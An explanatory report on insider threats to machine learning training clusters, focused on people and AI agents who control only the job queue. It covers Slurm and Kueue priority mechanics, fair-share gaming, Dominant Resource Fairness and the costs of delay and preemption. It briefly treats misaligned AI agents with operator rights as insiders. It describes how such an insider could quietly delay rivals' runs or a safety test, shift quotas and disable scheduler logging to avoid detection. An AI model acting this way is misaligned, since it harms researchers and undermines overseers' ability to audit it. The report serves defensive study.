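# Insider threats to machine learning training infrastructure: people and agents who control only the queue

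## Who controls the queue in a training system, and what they cannot touch

Companies, universities and public laboratories train machine learning models on clusters, which are large groups of networked machines fitted with graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. Demand for the chips usually exceeds supply, so a program called a scheduler keeps a queue of jobs and decides which run next and where. Some staff have permission to overrule the scheduler, and an organisation can give the same permission to an AI agent. This permission does not by itself give access to the training data or the model.

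A person who controls only the order and timing of work can delay a project, influence which research gets done and, in some circumstances, change the resulting model. They cannot directly copy the model or add bad examples to the data, which are the usual worries about insiders in AI.

### One job, from submission to finished model

A job is one unit of work submitted to a cluster, such as a training run or an evaluation. *Design and Operation of Shared Machine Learning Clusters on Campus* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the path a job takes at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where more than 480 people share some 160 GPUs. The researcher writes a short file that points to the code and states how many machines the job needs, with how many GPUs in each. The cluster's software turns the file into a script and puts it in the queue. Jobs mostly run first come, first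 served, within a quota that limits how much computing each user may have. When the job at the front is too big for the free machines, smaller jobs behind it may go ahead. This could keep the big job waiting indefinitely (starvation), so the system caps the number of GPUs that can go to jobs behind it before it runs.

Larger organisations add more rules. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters with about 24,000 GPUs in total, both running Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler. Each project has a quota. Slurm ranks waiting jobs by a priority number that depends on the project's allocation, the job's age and other factors, and it starts a job only when all the machines the job needs are free at once. After two hours, a running job becomes eligible for preemption, which means the scheduler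 may stop it to give its machines to another job. After seven days, the job must end. A training run that lasts several weeks is therefore split into a series of jobs, and whoever controls the queue can influence when each one starts.

The chain depends on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state from which it can resume. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling training performance, lists a checkpoint's contents as the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the running totals that the update rule keeps) and the seeds of the random number generators. Interruptions are common even when nobody interferes, and a single failed GPU can halt the whole job. The same paper cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days when Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs.

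*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) follows one real run from data to model. The run produced Apertus, an open language model from Swiss public institutions. Its developers gathered text and converted it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, which filled about 63 terabytes in some 2,800 files. The production run for the largest version then took roughly three months and over 6 million GPU hours. It saved a checkpoint every 250 updates to balance the time spent saving against the work a crash would lose. Shortly before each job's time ran out, the launch script wrote a last checkpoint, and the next job continued from there. The developers then needed more cluster time for instruction fine-tuning, evaluation and reinforcement learning.

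### What happens in each update

A model is a very large formula, and its weights (or parameters) are the adjustable numbers in it. Training finds good values for them by gradient descent. A loss function scores how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and the program nudges each weight the opposite way. Going through the whole dataset for every nudge would take far too long, so each update uses a minibatch, a small group of examples. Write $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ updates, $B_t$ for the minibatch and $\eta$ for the size of the step, known as the learning rate. Then

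$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{x \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t; x)$$

"Small" is relative here. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 24 million tokens per minibatch for XS.2, a model for writing code.

The gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on every minibatch so far, so the order of the data matters at least a little. For example, suppose a single weight w starts at 0 and is trained with a loss of ½(w − y)² and a step size of 0.5 on two examples, one with y = 1 and one with y = 0. If the y = 1 example comes first, w moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. In the opposite order, w stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. Real runs average over many examples and shrink the step size towards the end, which usually makes such differences much smaller.

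A large run splits each minibatch among many workers, each a process running the training program on its own chips. In synchronous training, all the workers finish computing their gradients before they combine them and update the weights, so a slow worker delays the step without changing its result. In asynchronous training, each worker sends its gradient when it is ready, and other workers may have updated the weights since it started computing. The gradient's staleness is the number of those updates. Suppose two workers in the toy example both start computing from w = 0. The first applies its gradient for y = 1, then the second applies its gradient for y = 0, which is now one update stale. The weight ends at 0.5, whereas fresh gradients in the same order gave 0.25.

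### Two levels of ordering, usually in different hands

Ordering happens at two levels. The cluster queue orders whole jobs. Within a run, a data loader sets the order of examples and the training software coordinates the workers.

Different people usually manage the job queue and the training settings. For Apertus, Coles and colleagues report that the scientific teams defined the training recipe and wrote the launch scripts, which set batch sizes, learning rates and checkpoint logic. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre ran the machines and Slurm. Poolside also separates the two in software. Its scheduler places jobs and chooses which running jobs to stop when a higher-priority job needs room. An internal data service called Blender mixes text sources according to set weights and a planned curriculum, then hands out the batches. The scheduler and Blender are separate programs with separate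 settings, and permission to change one need not include permission to change the other.

A queue operator does not normally choose data order. The division between running the queue and training models is weaker in small groups. Xu and colleagues note that in many universities campus IT staff or graduate students set up the cluster, and a student who looks after Slurm may well be training models on it too. Queue decisions can also affect data order, because a job that loses its machines has to restart from a checkpoint, and it resumes at the right place in the data only if its software saved that place.

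### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation, deliberately or not. The harm may be to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Control of a queue mostly affects availability, meaning whether computing is there when somebody needs it. The *insider threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is narrower because it refers to harm to the security of the United States.

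Some definitions of an insider used to require malice. Until 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It dropped that condition because its research found that people with legitimate access also cause harm without meaning to. Its present definition of insider risk covers "action or inaction", which suits a queue because an operator can notice a stuck job and leave it there without doing anything that a log would record.

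Most definitions of an insider still refer to people. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that deployers should also treat an AI model with authorised access as an insider, because the risk requires only access and a harmful action, whatever the intent. Their cases come from government, and their evidence of misbehaviour comes largely from controlled tests, which they say need not predict behaviour in deployment. Their argument about access still applies to a training cluster.

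A limited-privilege insider is a person or software agent with legitimate access to part of a system, in this case its scheduling, but not to data or weights. The main example is the queue operator, who has permission to change the order, priority or placement of other people's jobs. Official guidance on AI has focused on other threats. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026, and *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (Security Today, 2026) reports that the new section on AI warns of privileged insiders who could poison training data or alter model parameters, both of which require access that a queue operator lacks. *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes the AI material more narrowly, as covering the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Neither article mentions scheduling.

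### Roles and powers

The *scontrol* manual from SchedMD, which develops Slurm, distinguishes job owners, coordinators of team accounts, operators and administrators. Slurm's "operator" is the closest real role to the queue operator. In the table below, the columns on seeing, reordering and stopping jobs follow Slurm's rules. The other columns show the usual division of work, which file permissions and local practice can change.

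| Role | See job details | Reorder jobs | Stop jobs | Order data | Pause workers | Read data | Read weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job submitter | Own; others' unless the site hides them | Can only lower own | Own | In own run | In own run | What the run uses | Own run's |
| Team coordinator | Team's; others' unless hidden | Can only lower the team's | Team's | No | Only by suspending a whole team job | Not through this role | Not through this role |
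| Queue operator | All, including job scripts | Any job, up or down | Any job | No | Only by suspending or shrinking a whole job | No | No |
| Data-loading engineer | As a job submitter | As a job submitter | Own | Yes | Indirectly, since workers wait for batches | Usually | Not needed for the work |
| Machine administrator | All | Any job | Any job | Not their task, but often possible | Yes | Often possible | Often possible |
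| Automated agent | As its account allows | Only with operator rights | Own; others' only with wider rights | In runs it launches | In runs it launches | As its account allows | As its account allows |

A job script commonly names the data files and settings of a run, so a queue operator can often tell what the run is for from the script alone. Operators can also appoint other operators, according to SchedMD's *User Permissions* page. The two "No" entries at the end of the queue operator's row hold only where the storage system denies access to the operator's account, because Slurm does not enforce them.

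Machine administrators fall outside the limited-privilege group, because someone with full control of a machine can generally read any unencrypted data on it. Most people who train models also fall outside the group. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, notes that even junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data curation and weights. Poolside already uses agents to design and run experiments, monitor training and debug problems. An agent has the powers of its account, so one that works under an operator's account belongs in the operator's row.

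### Motives, and actions the rules allow

CISA divides insider threats into unintentional ones, caused by negligence or accident, and intentional ones, a category that covers both personal gain and personal grievance. For a queue, it helps to separate the two because GPU time is itself valuable. A malicious insider wants to cause harm, such as delaying a rival's project or keeping a safety test from ever running. A self-interested insider wants computing time for their own work or their friends', and accepts that others will wait. A careless insider has neither aim. For example, when a Slurm operator sets a job's priority by hand, it stays fixed until someone holds and releases the job. An operator who raises a job's priority for one urgent night and forgets about it may go on delaying other people's work for as long as that job waits.

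All three may stay inside the rules. A within-policy action is one that the system permits and the written rules do not forbid, whatever its motive. Suppose an operator moves one team's evaluation above another team's training run, and the training run starts two days late. The evaluation may have had a deadline, which would make this ordinary management. The operator may instead have been favoring friends on the evaluation team, or trying to make the training run miss its slot. In each case, the scheduler records the same job number, new priority, name and time.

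Favouring one run is not suspicious in itself, either. Coles and colleagues report that during the Apertus campaign, the computing centre gave the project's users their own Slurm priorities and temporarily added machines to meet release deadlines. Out of context, these planned changes would look like favouritism.

SchedMD states that operators and administrators can modify any job without the policy limits that bind ordinary users, so a quota that Slurm enforces on a researcher does not stop an operator from overriding it. Whether the override breaks a rule depends on whether anyone has written a rule about overrides. *AI Integrity* describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal statute on computer misuse, as untested against employees who use their authorised access to subvert models.

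### Three kinds of harm

Lost time is the most direct harm. Kokolis and colleagues measure a run's efficiency as the share of available time in which it makes real progress, excluding time spent queueing, restarting and redoing work since the last checkpoint. A queue operator can influence all three. Meta's two clusters are busy 83 and 85 per cent of the time, so a job that loses its place may have to wait for another.

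Skewed research choices are harder to see. Laboratories settle many design questions with ablations, small experiments that change one thing at a time. Poolside chose four changes between its two Laguna models this way, and the second model went from the start of training to release in five weeks. On a schedule like that, an experiment that waits too long in the queue finishes after the decision it was meant to inform. The queue therefore helps determine what the organisation learns, even when nobody falsifies a result.

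Changing the model is the most serious thing a queue operator could do, and the hardest. *AI Integrity* ranks degraded capability, efficiency and reliability among the easier forms of tampering, and sophisticated secret loyalties among the harder ones. The operator's usual permissions don't include access to the weights, so an operator acting alone would have to rely on side effects, such as a restart that loses the run's place in the data. A data-loading engineer, or someone who can slow individual workers, has a more direct way to change the model.

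## How a scheduler ranks jobs, and what its operators can see and change

The priority number by which Slurm ranks waiting jobs is a weighted sum, and jobs with larger numbers normally start sooner. Without its less common terms, the formula in SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, the part of Slurm's documentation that covers ranking, is

$$P = W_{\text{age}} f_{\text{age}} + W_{\text{share}} f_{\text{share}} + W_{\text{size}} f_{\text{size}} + W_{\text{part}} f_{\text{part}} + W_{\text{qos}} f_{\text{qos}} - \text{nice}$$

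Each $f$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that describes the job, and each $W$ is a weight that the site chooses. The age factor grows while a job waits and by default reaches 1 after seven days. The fair-share factor is high for a team that has recently used less than its allotted part of the cluster and low for a team that has used more. Past usage counts for less over time, with a default half-life of seven days, so 1,000 hours of computing today count as 500 in a week. The size factor favours large jobs unless the site reverses it.

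The other two factors depend on the job's partition, which is a named group of machines, and its quality of service (QOS), which is a service class such as "normal" or "urgent". The site gives each partition and QOS a rank, and Slurm divides that by the highest rank to get the factor. Users can lower their own jobs' priority by setting a nice value, but only privileged users can set a negative one, which raises a job's priority.

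### A worked example

Suppose a site sets weights of 1,000 for age, 10,000 for fair share, 5,000 for service class and zero for everything else. Job A has an age factor of 0.5, which is three and a half days of waiting on the default setting, but its team has used the cluster heavily, so its fair-share factor is 0.3. Job B is newer, with an age factor of 0.1, and its team has used the cluster less, so its fair-share factor is 0.6. Both jobs have a service-class factor of 0.2.

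| Job | Points for age | Points for fair share | Points for class | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| B | 100 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 7,100 |
| A, in a class with a factor of 0.8 | 500 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,500 |

Job B is ahead of job A, and waiting will not change that, because A can gain at most 500 more points from age and B gets older too. A's fair-share factor would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.56 for A to overtake B. An operator can put A first immediately by moving it to the higher class.

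Someone who can edit the weights could do the same without changing either job. If the fair-share weight fell from 10,000 to 1,000, A would score 1,800 and B 1,700. The weights are in Slurm's configuration file, which a queue operator cannot normally edit. SchedMD's manual for that file gives zero as the default for every weight, so a site that never sets them runs jobs in roughly the order they were submitted.

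Sites can weight priority factors very unequally. e-INFRA CZ's *Job Priority*, a page from a Czech research computing service, listed weights of 100,000 for age, 10 million for fair share and 1 billion for partition. One job in its GPU partition had a priority of 300,026,688, of which age contributed 17 points. At UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, partition also has the largest weight, followed by fair share and then age. Under the Czech settings, moving a job to a higher-priority partition could raise its priority far more than any amount of waiting.

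The formula alone does not determine the order in which jobs start. Slurm sorts jobs first by whether they can preempt others, then by whether they have a reservation (machines set aside for particular users for a fixed period), then by the tier of their partition, and only then by priority. A small job can also start before a bigger one that is still waiting for enough free machines (this is called backfill). A job that starts out of order is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an operator intervened.

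### What an operator can change

An operator can change most of the formula's inputs or bypass the formula. The table groups the changes that SchedMD documents and lists what appears in the standard queue and accounting records afterwards.

| Type of change | What the operator can do | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Enter a fixed number, or add or subtract points through the nice value | The new value |
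| Service class | Move a job to a class with more points or different limits | The new class |
| Hold or delay | Set priority to zero, set an earliest start time, make the job wait for another job, or cancel its credit for time waited | A hold, start time or dependency |
| Reservation | Set machines aside, and attach jobs to the reservation | The reservation and the jobs in it |
| Placement | Change the partition, or the machines a job must use or avoid | The new partition or list |
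| Preemption and interruption | Change a job's power to preempt through its class or partition, return a running job to the queue, suspend it or take away some of its machines | A restart count, a suspension or a smaller allocation |
| Entitlements | Change the accounts and users in the accounting database, including their shares | An entry in the database's list of transactions |

Entitlements are easy to overlook. SchedMD gives operators the right to modify any user or account in the database, so an operator can raise a team's share, and the formula then gives that team's jobs higher priority without a manual override on any of them.

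A job's owner can release a user hold but not an administrative hold, which Slurm applies by default when a privileged user holds a job. Holding a running job has no immediate effect, but the job will be held if it returns to the queue. When a long training run fails to restart after a crash, it makes sense to check for an old hold before looking for a software fault.

When Slurm suspends a job, it gives the job's CPUs to other jobs, but according to SchedMD the job keeps its "generic resources", the category that includes GPUs. Suspending a training run therefore stops the work without freeing its GPUs, so it doesn't make room for an urgent GPU job. Operators can still have good reasons to suspend a run, such as maintenance.

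By default, these records are better evidence of what happened than of who did it. A job's record holds its current priority, but not the previous one or the name of the person who changed it. For that, an investigator needs the text log of Slurm's central controller, which normally includes each update and the account that made it. Sites may not keep all of this for long. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* explains how to delete job records, suspensions and transactions from the database on a schedule. Slurm's command-line tool can also turn off scheduler logging while the system is running.

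Promoting other jobs is even harder for the victim to trace. If an operator delays a training run by moving five other jobs ahead of it, the run's own record does not change.

### Two priorities at Runway

Kubernetes, the main alternative to Slurm, is a system for running packaged programs across many machines. It originated in internet services. Xu and colleagues point out that it has no native job queue and no access control for individual users, so a shared training cluster needs extra software for both. Kueue, an add-on from the Kubernetes project, provides the queue.

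*No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, which trains video-generation models, uses Kueue. When a researcher submits a job, Kueue checks it against a quota and decides whether it may start. The standard Kubernetes scheduler then chooses machines for the job's pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs.

Teams with critical work have reserved queues, each with a quota of GPUs. Other work goes into a default queue, which has a small quota and borrows whatever the reserved queues are not using. In one example, team A is using 64 of its 80 GPUs, team B 24 of 40 and team C none of 32. The default queue can therefore borrow 64. When a team wants its GPUs back, Kueue suspends borrowing jobs, starting with those of the lowest priority and, among jobs of equal priority, the one that has run for the shortest time. The team may still wait 20 to 30 minutes for the old jobs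 to shut down. Runway reports that the arrangement raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points.

Each job on this cluster has two priorities. The Kueue priority determines which jobs Kueue admits first and which borrowing jobs it suspends first. A training run might have a Kueue priority of 1,000 and a routine evaluation 500. The pod priority, which belongs to Kubernetes, determines how readily the scheduler evicts a running pod to make room for another. Runway gives pods in the default queue a pod priority of −500 and pods in reserved queues 0. A job in the default queue can therefore be admitted first and still lose its machines before any job in a reserved queue, so anyone reviewing an operator's changes needs to see both priorities.

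Quotas give operators slower control, because Kueue applies a new quota when later jobs arrive. Lowering a team's quota therefore does not usually stop the jobs it is already running. Runway has an automatic check that blocks a configuration change if the reservations add up to more than the cluster's capacity. Kafonek and Dorsey credit this check with preventing more incidents than any other. It would not catch an operator who moved 20 GPUs from one team's quota to another's, because the total would stay the same.

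Kueue sometimes admits a job that then waits without machines. The quota may not match the hardware, someone may be using GPUs for debugging without Kueue counting them, or the job may ask for machines that do not exist. Kafonek and Dorsey describe such mismatches as deeply confusing to debug. A mismatch that an operator caused on purpose would have the same symptoms, and most engineers would reasonably look for a fault first.

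### What the queue reveals without access to data

Queue records reveal a good deal about the work, even without the job scripts. A sample record from the University of Memphis lists a job's name, owner, account, priority, service class, reason for waiting, working folder and output files. The file names include numbers that look like simulation settings. Machine learning researchers often name jobs in the same way, after the model, dataset or learning rate.

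An operator can often infer what a job is for from its size and timing, even when its name reveals nothing. Suppose a cluster limits jobs to seven days, as Meta's does, and one team starts a job on the same 128 machines every week for a month. This is probably a single long training run. With eight GPUs per machine, it uses about 688,000 GPU hours in four weeks, from which an operator could roughly guess the scale of the model. A burst of small jobs suggests ablations, and a group of evaluations straight after a long run may mean that a release is close. An operator who wanted to delay an important job could use these patterns to find it without seeing a model.

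Ordinary users can see much of this too. According to SchedMD, Slurm shows all of its queue information to every user by default. The PrivateData setting lets a site hide other people's jobs, usage and account details, along with reservations, partitions and the state of the machines, but it does not restrict operators.

Slurm's PrivateData setting is easy to get wrong. HPC Wiki recommends hiding accounts, users, usage, jobs and events, and notes that the option must be set in two configuration files, one for the scheduler and one for the accounting database. In a thread on Slurm's user mailing list, *Is there bug in PrivateData=jobs option of slurmdbd?* (2021), an administrator who had set it only in the scheduler's file found that ordinary users could still look up everyone's jobs through the accounting command. After the administrator added it to the other file, users could not find even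 their own jobs. On the same list, Sahu (2020), in *PrivateData does not filter the billing info*, reported that ordinary users on a test cluster could still see the details of every service class with privacy switched on. Newer versions of Slurm may behave differently, but a site can check quickly by logging in as an ordinary user.

Hiding the queue keeps research plans from colleagues, but those colleagues are also the people most likely to notice favouritism. Slurm has a command that breaks a job's priority down into its factors, and a researcher who can see the whole queue may notice that a newer job with a worse fair-share score has moved ahead. If researchers can see only their own jobs, they know only that those jobs are still waiting.

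### Users who game the rules

People without special permissions can also get more than their share by exploiting how a scheduler counts resource use. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed an allocation rule that removes much of the incentive to do this. Their talk slides give two real cases. A cloud provider had separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of a common kind of data-processing job. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy above a certain level, such as 80 per cent, and users reached the target by running loops that did nothing.

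Slurm's default accounting has a similar weakness because it counts only processor time toward a team's usage. SchedMD gives the example of a job that takes one processor and all 64 GB of memory on a machine with 16 processors. Slurm counts only one processor, although nobody else can use the other 15. On a GPU cluster, the same default would not count GPU use.

A site can fix this by counting memory and GPUs toward a job's usage too. If each processor counts as 1 and each gigabyte of memory as 0.25, a job with 1 processor and 60 GB counts as 16, and a job with 16 processors and 1 GB counts as 16.25. A job with 16 processors and 60 GB counts as 31, even though all three jobs leave the machine nearly useless to anyone else. Slurm therefore has an option to count only the largest item on each machine, which changes the three totals to 15, 16 and 16. The user then gains little by requesting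 less of one resource while taking all of another.

Users can also raise a job's priority by overstating its needs at sites that give larger requests more points. Users can instead split a job into short, small pieces, which fit into gaps in the schedule and start through backfill. The campus cluster that Xu and colleagues run also reserves some capacity for small jobs, which helps beginners but gives everyone else a reason to make their jobs look small. Slurm can limit how many of one user's jobs it considers for backfill, to prevent anyone from flooding the queue, but it sets no limit by default. Much of this splitting is harmless, and some of it helps by putting idle machines to use.

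Some sites forbid gaming the scheduler. An undated *Slurm User Guide* lists requesting more than necessary and "circumventing fairshare mechanisms" as unacceptable, with penalties that include permanent loss of access. Its rules apply only to users and don't cover overrides by operators.

### Making it pointless to lie

An allocation rule is strategy-proof if no user can do better by misstating what they need. This is fairly easy to achieve with a single resource. Max-min fairness divides the resource equally, and when somebody wants less than an equal part, it divides the surplus among the others. If three users share some processors and one wants only 20 per cent, the other two get 40 per cent each. A user gains nothing by asking for more than they need, because they have no use for the extra.

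Jobs need several resources at once, though, and it is less obvious what an equal division means when one user mostly needs memory and another mostly needs processors. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) compares users by the resource of which each takes the largest fraction. If user $i$ has an amount $a_{ij}$ of resource $j$, and the cluster has $R_j$ of it in total, the user's dominant share is

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{a_{ij}}{R_j}$$

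DRF applies max-min fairness to these shares. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a task for the user with the smallest dominant share.

Ghodsi and colleagues use a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. Suppose A runs $x$ tasks and B runs $y$. Equal dominant shares mean that

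$$\frac{2x}{9} = \frac{y}{3}, \quad \text{so} \quad y = \frac{2x}{3}$$

The processors run out when $x + 3y = 9$, which gives $x = 3$ and $y = 2$. A gets 3 processors and 12 GB, B gets 6 processors and 2 GB, and both have a dominant share of two-thirds. Four gigabytes are left over.

Suppose B overstates its needs. If B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, DRF still gives it enough processors for two tasks, and the extra memory is useless. If B claims to need 4 processors per task instead of 3, each task counts for more against its share. B then gets 6 processors and 1.5 GB, which is enough memory for only one and a half real tasks (the theory allows fractions).

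The same lie can succeed under a different rule, often favoured by economists, that gives everyone an equal part of each resource and lets them trade at market prices. In this example, A gets about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, which together use all the memory. If B claims to need 2 GB per task, B's allocation rises to 1.8 tasks and A's falls to 3.6. Schedulers that try to keep every machine as full as possible have the same problem, because a user can gain priority by pretending to need more.

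DRF is strategy-proof only under certain conditions. It treats the cluster as one big machine, and *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) shows how this can fail. If the 9 processors and 18 GB are split between a machine with 1 processor and 14 GB and another with 8 processors and 4 GB, user A can run at most two tasks, not the three that DRF allocates. Wang and colleagues propose a version for mixed machines, under which users cannot gain by exaggerating their needs, even if they coordinate.

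How the rule divides resources also depends on what counts as a user. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a design document for a Kubernetes scheduler, applies the rule to processors, memory and GPUs, but calculates a share for each job rather than each person. If two people each submit one large job to a cluster with 12 GPUs, each job gets 6. If one of them splits their job into three, each of the four jobs gets 3, so that person now has 9 GPUs without having lied about what any job needs. A quota for each user would prevent this.

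Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, argue that when jobs arrive and finish at random, strategy-proofness is unimportant and proportional fairness performs better. Network engineers have long used proportional fairness to share bandwidth, and in the example above it gives the same result as the market. Bonald and Roberts may well be right about everyday use, where few people know enough about the rest of the queue to work out which lie would help them. Their argument is less reassuring about somebody who watches the queue closely and cares about one particular job.

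None of these rules restrains an operator who can override them. Write $f$ for the allocation rule, $d_i$ for user $i$'s true needs, $d_i'$ for any false claim, $d_{-i}$ for what everyone else asks for, and $u_i$ for the number of useful tasks the user can run. Strategy-proofness means that

$$u_i\big(f(d_i, d_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(d_i', d_{-i})\big)$$

The guarantee has the same $f$ on both sides, so it compares telling the truth with lying only when the rule runs as published. An operator who can replace the rule has no need to lie. If an operator reserves all 9 processors for user B, B goes from two tasks to three and A gets nothing, although both users reported their needs honestly.

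An operator may not have to replace the rule to favor a user, because fair-sharing rules usually allow weights that give important users more. If two users with weights of 1 and 2 both want all of a resource, they get one-third and two-thirds of it. The users still cannot gain by lying, but whoever sets the weights decides which of them gets more.

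## What delay and preemption cost a training project

On a busy cluster, a modest change in who goes first can add days to other people's waits. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the size of the effect. Suppose jobs arrive at random, the cluster runs one job at a time, and a job that has started always finishes. Jobs belong to priority classes numbered from 1, the highest, and jobs in the same class run in order of arrival. The mean wait in class $k$ is then

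$$W_k = \frac{W_0}{(1-s_{k-1})(1-s_k)}$$

where $s_k$ is the load from class $k$ and all the classes above it, as a fraction of the cluster's capacity, and $s_0$ is zero. $W_0$ is the average time a new job would wait for the current job to finish. If every job takes exactly ten hours and the total load is 0.9, a new job finds the cluster busy nine times in ten, with five hours left to run on average, so $W_0$ is 4.5 hours.

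| Load from high class | Load from low class | Mean wait, high class | Mean wait, low class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 $W_0$ (6 hours) | 14.3 $W_0$ (64 hours) |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.5 $W_0$ (11 hours) | 25 $W_0$ (113 hours) |

The low-priority class waits 75 per cent longer in the second case, although the cluster's total workload is no greater. The average wait over all jobs is 45 hours in both cases, so a manager who watched only utilisation and the average wait would see no change. An operator could cause this by promoting jobs worth 30 per cent of the cluster's capacity.

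Waits also grow steeply as a cluster approaches full load. If high-priority jobs accounted for a load of 0.6 and low-priority demand raised the total to 1, the low-priority queue would grow without limit, while high-priority jobs would still start after about half a day. An operator can also lengthen waits by reserving machines for jobs that never arrive. At a load of 0.9, reserving 5 per cent of the machines this way raises the load on the rest to about 0.95 and roughly doubles the average wait.

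Real clusters run many jobs side by side, which shortens all these waits. In the simplest version of the formula for many machines, where each job needs only one machine, the low class's wait still rises by 75 per cent. Jobs that need several GPUs at once wait longer. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a month of records from an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs, tasks needing eight GPUs had a median wait of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as tasks needing one.

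Uneven job lengths also make waits longer. Chugh, Kandula and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Resource Allocation for ML Training*, analysed on the order of ten million jobs from Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning service. In more than half of the resource pools (sets of machines that customers reserve), the 99th-percentile job ran over ten times as long as the median. If nine jobs in ten took one hour and the tenth took 91, the average would still be ten hours, but $W_0$ would rise from 4.5 hours to 37, and every wait in the table would grow about eightfold.

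### What one preemption costs

Preemption takes machines away from a running job. Consider a training run on 1,024 GPUs that saves a checkpoint every hour and takes 15 minutes to restart. A preemption at a random moment destroys half an hour of work on average. With the restart, the run loses 45 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. The run also has to wait to get its machines back, and in the table below this wait is assumed to be 12 hours each time.

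| Cause of loss | Hours per preemption | Hours for ten | Share of a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work since the last checkpoint | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Restarting | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| Waiting for machines | 12 | 120 | 16.7% |

Ten preemptions waste about 1 per cent of the month's computing, but the waits take five days, a sixth of the month. Other users' jobs run on the GPUs during those days, so the cluster as a whole loses only the 1 per cent. A report on wasted computing would therefore leave out most of the harm to the project.

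Kokolis and colleagues derive a formula for the efficiency of a run that includes the time it spends in the queue. Let $r$ be the number of interruptions per day of running, $u$ the time a restart takes, $\Delta$ the interval between checkpoints and $q$ the wait before each restart, all in days. For a long run, and leaving out the time it takes to write checkpoints, the share of elapsed time that produces progress is approximately

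$$E \approx \frac{1 - r\,(u + \Delta/2)}{1 + r\,q}$$

In the example, ten interruptions in 25 days of running give an $r$ of 0.4, and the result is 0.82. Without the 12-hour waits, it would be 0.99. Kokolis and colleagues also give a shorter formula for long, high-priority runs, which omits $q$ because such runs hardly wait. Their records support this. The largest runs on one cluster did better than the full formula predicted because they had waited less than average. An operator who lowers a run's priority removes that advantage.

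### What large clusters have measured

Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of records from Meta's two research clusters, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. On the larger cluster, Slurm preempted 10 per cent of jobs. Hardware failures affected only 0.2 per cent, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 per cent of the running time, because large jobs fail more often. At that cluster's failure rate, a run on 1,024 GPUs would have about 25 hardware failures a month. A team used to restarting might not find ten preemptions on top of these unusual, although Slurm records preemptions under a different status.

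Failures also cause preemptions. Large jobs tend to have high priority, so when one fails and returns to the queue, Slurm may stop many smaller jobs to make room for it. One 1,024-GPU job at Meta failed and went back into the queue 35 times, causing 548 preemptions. Assuming that every job saved its progress hourly, Kokolis and colleagues estimated that such knock-on preemptions accounted for 16 per cent of the computing lost to hardware failures on the larger cluster. The estimate omits the time the smaller jobs then spent in the queue. Nobody intended any of this, and an operator who carelessly left a crashing job at high priority could cause the same thing.

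An operator's choice of machines also matters, because a few machines cause a disproportionate share of failures. Kokolis and colleagues found that faulty "lemon" machines made up 1.2 per cent of the larger cluster but affected 13 per cent of its daily jobs. Detecting and removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14 to 4 per cent. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, also reports that exclusions were concentrated on a few machines.

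A restart can disrupt training for much more than 15 minutes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, covers a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs that recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new training step, but the run then took 50 minutes to return to 95 per cent of its normal speed. Reflection puts the typical total at roughly an hour. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had finished speeding up.

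Only 77 per cent of the Beam run's elapsed time went into steps that counted toward the final model. About a third of the lost time, 1.7 days, passed while Reflection used the cluster for something else. These were ordinary operational decisions, and they show that how a cluster is allocated can delay a flagship run as much as many crashes can.

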